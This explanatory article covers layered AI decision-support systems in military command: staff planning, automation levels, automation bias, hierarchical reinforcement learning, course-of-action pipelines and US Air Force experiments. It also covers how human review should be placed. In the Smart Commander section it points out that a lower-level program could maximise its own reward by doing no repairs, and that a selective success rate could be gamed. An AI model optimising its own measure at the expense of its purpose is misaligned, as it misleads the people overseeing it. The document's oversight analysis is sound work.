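# Layered decision-support systems in military command, and how people should oversee their recommendations

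## Levels of command, decision-support systems and the human's part

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information and offers assessments or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces use these systems to sort intelligence, forecast an enemy's moves, plan routes and supplies, and propose courses of action, which are candidate plans stating who does what, where, when and why. Some of these systems work in layers, with the output of a higher level of command becoming the goal or limit for the level below. The commander at the end of the chain sees a few concrete options shaped by earlier choices.

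### Three levels of command

Doctrine, the principles an army teaches its officers, divides war into strategic, operational and tactical levels. *Levels of War*, a US Army course text, ties the strategic level to national objectives, the operational level to the planning and conduct of campaigns, and the tactical level to the techniques for winning battles and engagements.

Suppose an invader has occupied a province, and the government makes the strategic decision to recover it without carrying the war into a neighbouring state. An operational headquarters then plans a campaign to cut the occupier's supplies by taking a railway junction, while staying on the defensive everywhere else. A brigade of a few thousand soldiers has to capture a bridge on the road to the junction, and its commander makes the tactical decisions about where and when to cross and with what artillery. Each decision limits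 the choices of the people below. The brigade commander may not send troops through the neighbouring state, even if that route is open, and has no say in whether to land on the coast instead, because the headquarters has already chosen the junction.

*Distinctions Between the Levels of War*, from the same course, describes the levels as a spectrum with no precise lines between them, where the operational level links the strategic and tactical levels.

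The link between tactical results and strategic aims can fail. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army officer, describes how American forces in Vietnam measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units inflated their counts to please their superiors, and even an honest count would have revealed little about the enemy's will to keep fighting, which was what mattered strategically. Gallitelli cites a later history by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the body count an effective measure. Software that scores tactical options by a similar number would produce similarly misleading scores more quickly.

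### How a staff plans

A commander above the smallest units does not plan alone. A staff of officers prepares the decision. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older field manual, sets out seven steps, and The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, an extract from a more recent commercial handbook, lists the same seven:

1. The staff receives the mission from the headquarters above.
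2. It analyses the mission: what the task requires, what is known about the enemy and the ground, and what limits apply.
3. It develops courses of action.
4. It analyses each one, usually by war-gaming, in which officers play out the plan against the enemy's likely reactions.
5. It compares the courses of action.
6. The commander approves one, with or without changes.
7. The staff writes the orders.

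For the brigade at the bridge, step 3 might produce three options: a frontal assault at dawn, a night crossing upstream or a helicopter landing. Staffs that serve several armed services together follow much the same sequence, as the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy's *Introduction to the Joint Operation Planning Process (JOPP)* shows.

The commander does more than give the approval in step 6. A planning chart from the Marine Corps Association lists what officers need before they can develop courses of action: an approved mission statement, the commander's intent and the commander's guidance on which kinds of plan to look for. That step also produces the commander's directions for the war game and the criteria for judging the options. In a process that works well, the commander has influenced the options several times before choosing among them. Kuczynski (2023) writes in *Military Decision-Making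 Process* that the process needs the commander's involvement to succeed, and introduces a handbook on it. The handbook is meant to reverse poor results that the US Army had observed in its training exercises, so human staff work is an imperfect standard for measuring software.

Commander's intent is a short statement of why the operation is taking place and what the situation should look like when it ends. For the brigade, it might be "Open the road to the junction for the division behind us by noon." If the bridge collapses, the officers on the spot know to look for another crossing rather than hold the ruined bridge.

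The US Army defines mission command as an approach to command and control that gives subordinates the power to decide and decentralises execution as far as the situation allows (Stenson and Crisco, 2019, *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*). Command and control is the wider term for the exercise of authority over assigned forces and for the people, procedures and equipment that carry it out. Commanders trust subordinates to decide because subordinates often understand a battle better than their superiors while it is going on, when the enemy behaves unexpectedly or a route becomes impassable (The Lightning Press, *Mission Command*).

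Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* says the American version of mission command is modeled on the German practice of *Auftragstaktik* (roughly, command by assigning missions). The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* also endorses mission command. Practice lags behind doctrine, however, and in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, the general in charge of the Army's training and doctrine concedes that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere". The principle still matters for anyone who designs a layered system, because a lower level that is given a task and limits but not the purpose behind them has no basis for departing from the plan when it should.

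### Advice and action

Software can be used at any step of this process. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines decision-support systems as all computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts them by what they produce. Descriptive systems collect and present data, predictive systems forecast what may happen and how likely it is, and prescriptive systems recommend what to do. One system may do all three in a single message. In an invented example from the ICRC, the software identifies a vehicle as a threatening enemy tank with 85 per cent confidence and recommends a strike with long-range artillery.

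Older systems follow rules that people wrote and always give the same output for the same input. One example is a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Systems built on machine learning derive their own rules from examples. One might classify an object as a missile because it resembles the objects labelled "missile" in its training data. These systems can handle questions for which nobody could write down the rules, but the ICRC warns that their users find it harder to see what an output is based on and that their failures are harder to anticipate in testing.

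An autonomous weapon differs from a decision-support system because it carries out a decision rather than shaping one. Once a person has activated it, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The ICRC's legal position follows the same division, in that people must make the legal judgements about an attack but may use software to inform those judgements.

Advisory systems are no less important than weapons with autonomous functions. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting, so most of what determines an attack happens before anyone decides to launch it. They also expect forces to use the two kinds of system together.

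### From CADET to the systems in use

Software for planning battles was being developed well before the current interest in AI. In 1996 the Carnegie Group, a Pittsburgh company, began developing CADET, the Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool, with US Army funding. An officer gave CADET the main activities of a course of action, a list of the units on both sides and a digital map. The program broke each activity into smaller tasks, assigned them to units, routes and time slots, estimated losses and fuel use, and added the enemy's probable reactions and the replies to them. It produced a timetable of the whole battle. In the late 2000s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a more ambitious project called Deep Green. One component projected the possible results of a commander's plan, a second ranked the possible futures by likelihood, flexibility and usefulness,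 and a third let the commander sketch plans on a screen and choose from a list of options. Machine learning then shifted attention from planning to sorting data. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017, applied image recognition to drone video, of which the US military had gathered more than 4 million hours by 2019. Language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce text of their own, have since brought attention back to planning. Gallitelli's main case is COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action for a staff to consider.

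Four systems come up most often in discussions of current practice:

- The Maven Smart System, the American platform that grew out of Project Maven, marks likely targets in imagery and other sensor data and can propose which weapon to use against them.
- Gospel, an Israeli system, recommends buildings and other structures as targets.
- Lavender, also Israeli, marks individual people as suspected members of armed groups, according to press investigations; the Israeli military has described it as a database for cross-checking intelligence.
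- Delta, a Ukrainian system, merges reports from drones, satellites and soldiers into a shared map, so that it mostly shows where forces are and leaves the choice of action to its users.

Outsiders know about these systems largely from journalists, manufacturers and official statements. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that, without privileged access, it is difficult to establish what part a system played in a particular use of force. They also found few details about advisory systems at the strategic level. As of September 2024, most of the reported examples were operational or tactical.

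### What can be automated, and how far

Calling a system "automated" doesn't specify which parts of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree. Delta, for example, does much of the gathering but little of the choosing. An autonomous weapon, once active, performs all four functions.

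For the third function, the choice, Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-level scale that goes back to earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. The right-hand column below shows what each level leaves to the person.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Finds the options, chooses and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Compares them all and chooses |
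| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or looks for another |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Stops the action in time or lets it run |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Has to ask |
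| 9 | Acts, and decides for itself whether to inform the person | May never find out |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

Level 4 is the highest level at which the software only advises. At level 5 it also executes, and from level 6 onwards it acts unless somebody prevents it. The layered systems that concern an oversight designer are mostly at levels 3 and 4, where a person still chooses but no longer sees all the options.

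Critics point out that the scale treats automation and human control as a single quantity, so that more of one must mean less of the other. Yet a good map display can automate a lot of work and leave its user with more control than before. The levels are most useful as a vocabulary for describing automation, and Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone had expected.

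Which function the machine takes over makes a measurable difference. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty people worked on a simulated control task with varying kinds of automation, which sometimes failed. Automating the execution helped performance most while everything worked, but people who had lost that part of the task recovered worse after a failure. When the computer selected among options, people had less work and a better grasp of the situation, but results improved only slightly. The most surprising finding was that performance was significantly worse when person and machine generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. The experiment was small, and a laboratory control task is very different from the work of a brigade headquarters. The result is still a reason to test a design in which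 staff and software draft courses of action together before assuming that it combines the strengths of both.

### What "human in the loop" can mean

Officials and manufacturers often assure people that a human remains "in the loop", meaning that the system's output takes effect only through a person's decision. ("On the loop" usually means that a person watches and can intervene.) Levels 2 to 5 all keep a human in the loop, although at level 2 the brigade commander studies every crossing the software can find, while at level 5 the commander presses a button.

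An early trial of CADET shows how much the amount of human work can vary. For five scenarios from US Army exercises, the experimenters had battle timetables that teams of four or five officers had produced by hand in three to four hours, or about 16 person-hours each. CADET computed its own versions in less than two minutes. A retired officer then reviewed and lightly edited them in about 20 minutes, bringing the total to 0.4 person-hours. Both methods had a human in the loop, but the second took one fortieth of the labour. Nine serving officers, who did not know which timetables came from the software, gave the two sets statistically indistinguishable grades. However, one person did all the reviewing and the judges graded only documents, so the trial could not show whether 20 minutes were enough to catch a serious mistake.

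Merging steps further reduces the human's part in a decision. Separate officers once identified an object, judged the threat and picked a weapon, and each had a chance to notice an error. Now one system may deliver a single proposal. The ICRC is concerned that the remaining person decides only whether to rely on the system, and that this decision becomes harder with every step the software takes over. The ICRC calls the outcome a human "rubber stamp". Nadibaidze and colleagues add that it is misleading to picture one person facing one machine, since several systems and several people usually contribute to a decision.

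In a layered system, the assurance must therefore be checked at each level of command. For example, software at the operational headquarters may propose a single objective, which an officer there approves in seconds, before the brigade commander chooses freely among three crossings (level 3 on the scale).

### Following and overriding advice

A person with real authority over a recommendation can still use it badly, in either of two directions.

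Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, and it leads to two kinds of error. A staff makes an error of commission if it follows the software's recommendation to send a brigade to the northern bridge despite a scout's report that the bridge is down. It makes an error of omission if the software raises no alarm about enemy artillery near the crossing and nobody looks at the drone pictures that show the guns. People's belief that they would not make such errors offers little protection. In one study, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would never respond to such an alert that way.

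Algorithm aversion is the reverse, in which a person rejects automated advice that they should have followed given its accuracy. For example, an officer ignores the route-planning software's warning of a flooded ford because he remembers that it was wrong once last month. He loses half a day, although the software's record on such warnings is better than the staff's.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it (rejecting or changing it) when it is wrong. For example, a staff relies on the software appropriately if it accepts the recommendation to use the northern bridge on most days but rejects it on the day the scout reports that the bridge is down.

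How often people accept recommendations does not measure how well they oversee them. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are right, and rejecting a right one leads to a wrong decision. A staff that accepts all 100 makes 10 mistakes. A second staff rejects only the 10 wrong ones and makes no mistakes. A third accepts the 10 wrong ones and rejects 10 right ones, so it makes 20 mistakes and would have done better to approve everything unread. The second and third staffs both accept 90 recommendations.

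In another CADET experiment, in 2000, eight majors and lieutenant colonels planned for two tactical scenarios. One group planned by hand and the other used a system built around CADET, and the groups swapped methods for the second scenario. The officers using the software made only a few changes to what it produced. They may have agreed with most of the plan, and they did express general satisfaction with its quality. But they would also have made few changes if they had trusted the software too readily after their four hours of training on it. To tell which explanation is right, an evaluator has to know which parts of the plan were wrong before the officers saw it.

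## How a layered system narrows the options

CADET, the planning program from the 1990s, worked out the details of a course of action that an officer had already chosen. A layered system also helps make the earlier choices. Each level generates and scores options, then discards all but a few before anyone at the next level sees them. Designers build systems this way because the number of complete plans multiplies with every decision, and no staff or computer can work them all out in detail.

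### A relief column and three cuts

Suppose enemy forces have surrounded a town, and a relief column of trucks and armoured escorts needs a supply route to reach it. In this invented example, the planning software works in three stages:

1. It lists twelve broad concepts, such as taking the coast road, crossing the hills by night or ferrying supplies over a lake. It scores them on rough figures for distance, road capacity and enemy strength, and keeps three.
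2. It develops each of the three concepts into eight schemes, which name the units that will secure each bridge and junction. It scores the 24 schemes and keeps four.
3. It develops each of the four schemes into ten detailed plans, with departure times, fuel stops and artillery support. It scores the 40 plans and shows the commander three.

Working out every concept in full would produce 12 × 8 × 10 = 960 complete plans, but the software scores only 12 + 24 + 40 = 76 items.

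| Stage | Items scored | Items kept | Complete plans removed | Complete plans still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 12 | 3 | 720 | 240 |
| Schemes | 24 | 4 | 200 | 40 |
| Detailed plans | 40 | 3 | 37 | 3 |

Each concept could have led to 80 complete plans, so dropping nine concepts removes 720, three quarters of all the possible plans. The software makes this first cut when it has the least information about bridges, units and timing. The best plan may have been among the 720, but nobody can check by reading them, because the software never wrote them. At most, its records contain a short description and a score for each of the nine concepts.

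The same arithmetic applies to any three-stage system. If the stages generate b₁, b₂ and b₃ items from each starting point and keep k₁, k₂ and k₃ in total, the software scores b₁ + k₁b₂ + k₂b₃ items. The first cut removes (b₁ − k₁) × b₂ × b₃ complete plans, and the second removes (k₁b₂ − k₂) × b₃. A designer can use these formulas to see the effect of keeping more items at the first cut. Keeping six concepts instead of three would raise the number of items scored from 76 to 100. The first cut would then remove 480 plans and the second 440. The commander would still see three plans, but the software would have rejected more of the others at a stage where it had data on which bridges each one depended on.

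The counts also don't guarantee variety. All four surviving schemes may use the coast road, leaving the commander to choose among three timetables for one route. A designer who wants the commander to choose between routes has to add a rule that the final three come from different concepts.

### Options and subgoals in reinforcement learning

The first of three common designs comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the situation, takes an action and receives a reward or penalty. Over many attempts it develops a policy, a rule for choosing the actions that earn the most reward in the long run. Programs trained this way have beaten strong human players at several games, but they struggle with long operations and many units, because the number of possible situations grows too fast for them to try.

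Hierarchical reinforcement learning reduces the problem by letting an upper level choose among whole blocks of behaviour. Researchers usually call such a block an option, a term that Black and Darken (2024), in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, trace to work by Richard Sutton and colleagues in 1999. An option has three parts:

- The start condition lists the situations in which the option is available. "Secure the river bridge" is available once engineers and an escort have reached the assembly area.
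- The policy determines what to do while the option runs, such as sending scouts ahead or waiting for artillery.
- The stopping condition determines when the option ends, for example when the escort holds both banks or has lost a quarter of its vehicles.

The upper level has to compare options that take different lengths of time. It does so by estimating the value of starting option o in situation s:

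Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′)]

In this formula, the option runs for k steps and earns the rewards r₁ to rₖ. It stops in situation s′, and max Q(s′, o′) is the value of the best option available there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the expected value, an average over possible outcomes, because the rewards and duration are uncertain.

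For the relief column, suppose the hill road takes three days and loses 1 point a day for fuel and risk. The coast road takes one day but loses 4 points because enemy artillery covers it. Both lead to the same river crossing, and the best continuation from there is worth 10 points. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, the hill road is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58 and the coast road is worth −4 + 9 = 5, so the software chooses the coast. With γ at 0.95, the hill road is worth 5.72 and the coast road 5.5, so it chooses the hills. A programmer may have set γ to make training run smoothly, but its value can determine which road the column takes, and the lower level then plans only for that road.

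The hierarchy also excludes any behaviour that its options do not contain. The column might do best to start along the coast and turn inland halfway, but the upper level can't choose that route if the coast-road option has no stopping point at the turning. Black and Darken acknowledge the general problem that the best solution a hierarchy allows may not be the best solution to the original task.

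Feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 1992, works more like a chain of command. An upper level sets a subgoal, and the level below earns its reward for reaching it, whether or not that helps the overall mission. Each level receives only the information it needs for its own choices.

Black, a US Marine Corps officer, and Darken, a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, are adapting this idea to a combat simulation. Their design has three levels of software with the names Commander, Manager and Operator:

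- The Commander might choose an offensive or defensive posture and assign groups of units to areas. It passes down a subgoal and a condition for ending it.
- Managers turn the subgoal into narrower ones, such as places for particular units to reach and tasks to do there.
- Each Operator moves one unit. Only the Operators' actions change anything on the game board.

The levels also work from different maps. In one illustration, the Commander receives a board of 20 by 20 spaces as a grid of 5 by 5 cells, each totaling the contents of 16 spaces. A cell might show two enemy units but not which side of a river they are on. An Operator receives a detailed map of its immediate surroundings, with everything farther away compressed into a border around it. Coarse maps make long-range planning manageable, but Black and Darken warn that the lost detail may lead to worse decisions.

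Their early results suggest that a program with a narrow view can do nearly as well as one with the full view in a small game. They trained programs on a 10-by-10 board with one city and two to four units a side, always from the same starting position. Over 1,000 games, a program with the full view averaged 1,096 points and one with a local view averaged 1,071, while a hand-written script averaged 814. When the starting positions varied, programs with a local view learned faster than the one with the full view, although the researchers had not yet compared those programs with the script. These experiments tested programs individually, and the three levels had not yet played together.

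In another experiment, they built a program that held several patterns of behaviour, predicted the game score each would achieve from the current position, and used the most promising one for the next move. It scored 62.6 per cent better than the best single pattern. Adding more patterns improved it further, even when the new ones performed poorly on average, probably because they worked well in a few unusual situations. A system that kept only the options with the best average record would have discarded those patterns.

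### A pipeline that generates, simulates and scores

The second design follows the steps of staff planning and gives each one to a separate piece of software. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, set out such a pipeline, with planning steps drawn from US Army manuals. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the order from the headquarters above and extracts the tasks, their purpose and any limits. The order also contains the intentions of the commanders one and two levels up.
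2. Other programs combine terrain, weather and reports from sensors into a map of the enemy. Solid lines mark units that someone has observed, and dashed lines mark units whose positions the software has estimated from the terrain and the enemy's usual practice.
3. The software generates several courses of action for the enemy and ranks them by likelihood and threat. It also generates several for its own side.
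4. It simulates each friendly course of action against the most likely enemy one.
5. It scores the results on probability of success, expected damage and reliability, and recommends the best course of action to the commander.

The pipeline narrows the range of enemy actions it considers as well as the range of friendly plans. Suppose the enemy has a 60 per cent chance of defending the coast and a 40 per cent chance of defending the hills. Plan A succeeds 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 20 per cent in the second, or 56 per cent overall. Plan B succeeds 70 and 60 per cent of the time, or 66 per cent overall. A simulation against only the most likely enemy action favours plan A, although plan B is more likely to succeed overall. Human staffs have a similar weakness, and in a second paper Black and Darken (2024) complain that present-day analysis takes very little account of how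 an adversary might react. A designer could correct the fault in step 4 by testing every friendly plan against several enemy plans, but this would require more simulation.

Mistakes in early steps also affect later ones. If the language model overlooks a sentence in the order that forbids crossing a border, every later step may work perfectly and still produce an unusable plan. Park and colleagues therefore call for the highest precision in mission analysis. They also want a different kind of simulation for each level of command. An operational simulation represents a unit's combat power as a single number on a map of squares or hexagons, while a battalion simulation shows individual weapons. An operational simulation of the relief column could compare the forces on two roads without checking whether a particular bridge can bear a tank's weight.

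Park and colleagues are confident that current AI can generate all possible courses of action, given good data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. They support this with a worked example of a battalion attacking a hill and a road, but report no experiment. The claim is hard to accept for larger operations, since even the simplified relief column had 960 possible plans. The paper is more useful as a description of where the software would discard options than as evidence that it would discard the right ones.

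### Language models that draft and revise

In the third design, a language model writes the plan directly. The best-known early example is COA-GPT, which Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory presented in 2024. The user supplies the mission as text and images, and the system adds military doctrine and specialist knowledge to the model's instructions. The model drafts courses of action within seconds. The commander comments in ordinary language, and the model revises the draft. The developers tested the plans in a version of the computer game StarCraft II that they had adapted to a military scenario.

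An officer planning for the relief column could type "keep the trucks off the coast road after dawn" into a language model and get a new plan at once, without learning a programming language or a scoring system. But the new plan would still be a revision of the model's first idea. The relief-column software at least scored its twelve concepts before dropping nine, while a language model can go straight to the hill road without showing any alternatives. If the draft omits the lake, the officer can't tell whether it was left out for a reason or never generated. Asking for several drafts helps only if they differ in substance.

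*Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), which Goecks and Waytowich co-wrote, cites an earlier use of the same approach in disaster response, where users improved plans in conversation with a language model. Besides writing comments, people can steer such a system by demonstrating what they want, correcting a proposed action or ranking the results. Madison and colleagues regard how to combine these methods, and how to infer from them what a person intends over a long operation, as open research problems.

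Later work divides the task among more components. In the pipeline from Park and colleagues, the language model reads the order and other programs handle simulation and scoring, so an officer can inspect the extracted tasks before any plan exists. Operational systems also use language models at an earlier stage of the process. Park and colleagues cite a March 2026 report in *The Washington Post* that the Maven Smart System uses Claude, an Anthropic model, to analyse intelligence and help prioritise potential targets. That ranking also narrows the options, because planners are likely to spend their time on the targets at the top.

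### Smart Commander, a two-level system

*Smart Commander* (Si, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses hierarchical reinforcement learning to decide which missions a military aircraft fleet should accept, which aircraft should fly them, and how to organise repairs and spare parts. The system was tested in 720-hour simulations with 12 aircraft, six maintenance bays and five types of spare part.

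The system has one program at the upper level and three at the lower. The names suggest officers, but all four are software.

| Program | What it receives | What it decides | What raises its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Commander | All requested missions, aircraft lifetimes, repair and supply data, stock levels | Which missions to accept | A weighted sum of the three rewards below |
| Flight Commander | The accepted missions and aircraft lifetimes | Whether each aircraft flies, stands by or goes for maintenance | Successful missions and available aircraft; a failed mission costs twice what a success would earn |
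| Maintenance Commander | The accepted missions, repair times and costs, and the flight decisions | Which bays to use | Lower repair costs and shorter repairs |
| Resource Commander | The accepted missions, supplier prices and delivery times, stock levels, and the maintenance decisions | Which parts to order, from whom and how many | Lower costs for buying, waiting and storage |

The lower-level programs act every simulated hour. The General Commander acts only after the missions it has accepted are over, and a mission lasts between two and ten hours. Its learning rule resembles the formula for options, except that, as printed, it adds up the rewards during a mission without discounting them and discounts only what comes afterwards. Si and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so this changes little over ten hours.

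The options narrow when the General Commander passes on its list of missions. A mission it has rejected does not appear in the data of the three programs below, so the Flight Commander can't report that two idle aircraft could have flown it. Decisions within the lower level also limit one another, since the choice of aircraft affects the repairs, which affect the orders for parts.

This division keeps each program's task manageable. Twelve aircraft with three choices each allow 3¹² = 531,441 different assignments. Combining those with the 64 ways of using six bays gives about 34 million options, not counting orders for spare parts. Si and colleagues compared the divided system with one large learning program, which they call flat, and with a set of fixed rules. The table gives averages from five training runs of the learning programs under normal conditions.

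| Measure | Fixed rules | Flat learning program | Smart Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft available | 92.3% | 94.5% | 96.2% |
| Missions successful | 81.6% | 87.3% | 92.1% |
| Total cost (thousands) | 1,150 | 1,890 | 1,230 |
| Cost per unit of mission reward | 2.3 | 1.22 | 0.75 |
| Training time (hours) | None | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Smart Commander clearly outperformed the flat program, including when the simulated aircraft were less reliable. Si and colleagues report that doubling the failure rate reduced Smart Commander's performance by 3.2 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for the flat program.

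Si and colleagues state that Smart Commander was best on every measure, but the fixed rules had a lower total cost. This did not make the rules more efficient, because they appear to have earned less than a third as much from missions, based on dividing total cost by cost per unit of reward. Another measure adds a penalty for ordering more parts than the stores can hold, so it can't be lower than the ordinary cost ratio. The paper gives Smart Commander 0.05 on this measure and 0.75 on the ordinary ratio, so one of these figures, or the definition, must be wrong.

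The success rate can also mislead, because it counts only missions that the fleet attempted, and the General Commander chooses those missions. A program could reach 100 per cent by accepting one easy mission a month. Smart Commander's high mission earnings suggest that it did not do this, but the success rate alone cannot rule it out. Anyone evaluating a layered system should ask for results that include the options its upper level turned down.

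The rewards have a similar gap. In the printed formula, the Maintenance Commander's reward is always zero or negative, and it is zero when every bay is idle, so a program that maximised only this reward would repair nothing. The General Commander's weighted sum includes available aircraft, but the formulas give that sum to the upper level and not to the program that assigns the bays. The trained system had 96 per cent of aircraft available, so it evidently did carry out repairs, and the software probably contains constraints that the formulas omit. A reviewer would want to see those constraints, because a lower level can score well on its own measure while failing its purpose.

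### What the Air Force experiments found

People have worked with machine-made plans in a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first as a two-week event in which software developers built tools alongside American and Canadian military operators. Each of the first three sprints dealt with one part of battle management, and an experiment in May 2026, called MASH, combined the parts.

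Much of the published evidence comes from the organisation that ran the experiments. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) covers the first two sprints and quotes Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme. The Department of War also published an account of the second sprint. Deb Henley, of an Air Force public affairs office, described the third in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), which gives the most favourable figures for the software. She also covered MASH in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026).

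| Experiment | People without the tools | With the software | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 (2025) | Not stated | About seven times as fast | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2 (2025) | 3 courses of action in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds | Accuracy "on par" with people, but some plans were not fully workable |
| DASH 3 (September 2025) | About 19 minutes; 48% of options valid | Less than a minute | 97% valid for the best tools |
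| MASH (May 2026) | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in about the same time | No figures |

In the second sprint, the software had to match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. Breaking Defense calculated that it produced plans about 400 times as fast as the human staff. The general warned that some of them would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. He expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. He also noted that the developers had only two weeks to write the software. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of an Air Force press release from a few days earlier.

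The official account and the general's warning can both be true, because software may be as accurate as people and still produce many bad plans if people do too. In the third sprint, fewer than half of the human options were valid.

The error rate matters more when a tool produces many solutions. According to the Department of War, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025) puts the output at 30 times that of teams without software. No commander can read 300 solutions to one problem, so a second program or a member of staff has to narrow them down. In one case, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and the developers could have raised this to more than 90 per cent with a single adjustment. At 70 per cent, a batch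 of 300 would contain 90 faulty solutions. It is encouraging that the fix was so simple, but it also shows that one wrong setting can spoil a large share of the output.

The third sprint moved on to fuller courses of action, which included routes, fuel, timing, risk and supporting aircraft. Seven teams supplied tools to American, Canadian and British operators. The difference between 97 and 48 per cent is large, but it compares the best software with typical human performance. Henley gives no average for all seven teams and does not explain how many plans the judges examined or what made a plan valid. One lieutenant who took part described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", a useful start that still needed work.

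The comparison with the second sprint is also limited because the third sprint's simulation did not fully include weather, which the general had used to illustrate the software's mistakes. People added events such as airfield closures by hand. The tools may well have improved, but the 97 per cent does not show that they had overcome this weakness. The organisers also reported seeing no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant statements that language models sometimes produce, but noted that unfamiliar military terms and abbreviations remained a risk.

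MASH comes closest to a working version of the staged pipeline. It linked three functions:

1. The first recommended what action to take against a target.
2. The second ranked the aircraft, weapons or other capabilities that could achieve the desired effect.
3. The third took the ranked matches in turn and added whatever support each needed, to produce full courses of action.

Different companies supplied the tools, and government software passed data between them. If the second tool left electronic jamming off its list, the third would not build a plan around jamming, however good that plan might have been. The third tool's developers might work for another company and have no part in the omission. The speed figure for MASH comes from one captain's description of his team's work. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) quotes the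 programme's director as saying that the data analysis was still under way and that early trends pointed to much faster decisions.

*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) describes a later sprint with harder problems, in which the rules for using force changed while operators were working. Such a change tests whether software can drop a plan that was acceptable a few minutes earlier. The article gives no figures for speed or validity.

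The validity figures in these experiments cover only the plans that the software delivered. A tool could reach 97 per cent by offering variations on one safe approach and leaving out better ones. To judge how the tools narrow the options, evaluators would also have to examine a sample of those the tools rejected or never developed. The published figures do not cover these.

### Two levels, simple simulations and one point of feedback

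Research on hierarchical learning has mostly dealt with smaller structures than a real chain of command. In their 2024 review, Madison and colleagues found that such studies typically used only two levels. Smart Commander, two years later, also has two. Black and Darken planned at least three but tested their components separately. MASH had three stages, but all belonged to one battle-management task and did not link a strategic decision to a campaign and then to a single engagement.

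The simulations are also much simpler than war. Black and Darken's game is deliberately basic and always produces the same result from the same moves. Smart Commander includes random breakdowns, but it manages maintenance for 12 aircraft and has no opponent who adapts to its decisions. Si and colleagues call for more realistic models and eventually for trials with real aircraft data.

The most important gap for oversight concerns human feedback. Madison and colleagues found that the hierarchical systems that learned from human feedback received it at only one level. In a headquarters, officers at several levels would correct the software, perhaps at the same time and for conflicting reasons. An operational officer might restore the lake route after the brigade's software had spent an hour planning for the hills. The system would then have to reopen a choice its lower level had treated as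 settled. The results from Smart Commander and DASH do not show how well it would do this.

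## What is lost between levels, and where to place human review

In the relief-column example, the software drops nine concepts at the start and gives the commander three detailed plans. Reading those plans closely will not reveal what was dropped, and an officer can restore the lake route only after noticing that it is missing. Human review of the final recommendation therefore comes too late to catch some of the most important mistakes.

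### What a final approval cannot repair

Suppose the best plan has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each of the three cuts, and that the cuts are independent. The chance that it reaches the screen is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so in about 27 operations out of 100 the best plan has been eliminated before the commander sees anything. Always picking the best of the three plans on the screen does not change that figure. Rejecting all three and running the software again helps only if something in the earlier stages changes.

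A check that halves the loss at one cut, from 10 to 5 per cent, raises the plan's chance of reaching the screen to 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.7695, or about 77 per cent. The result is the same whichever cut the designer chooses. Checks of the same quality at all three cuts would raise the chance to about 86 per cent.

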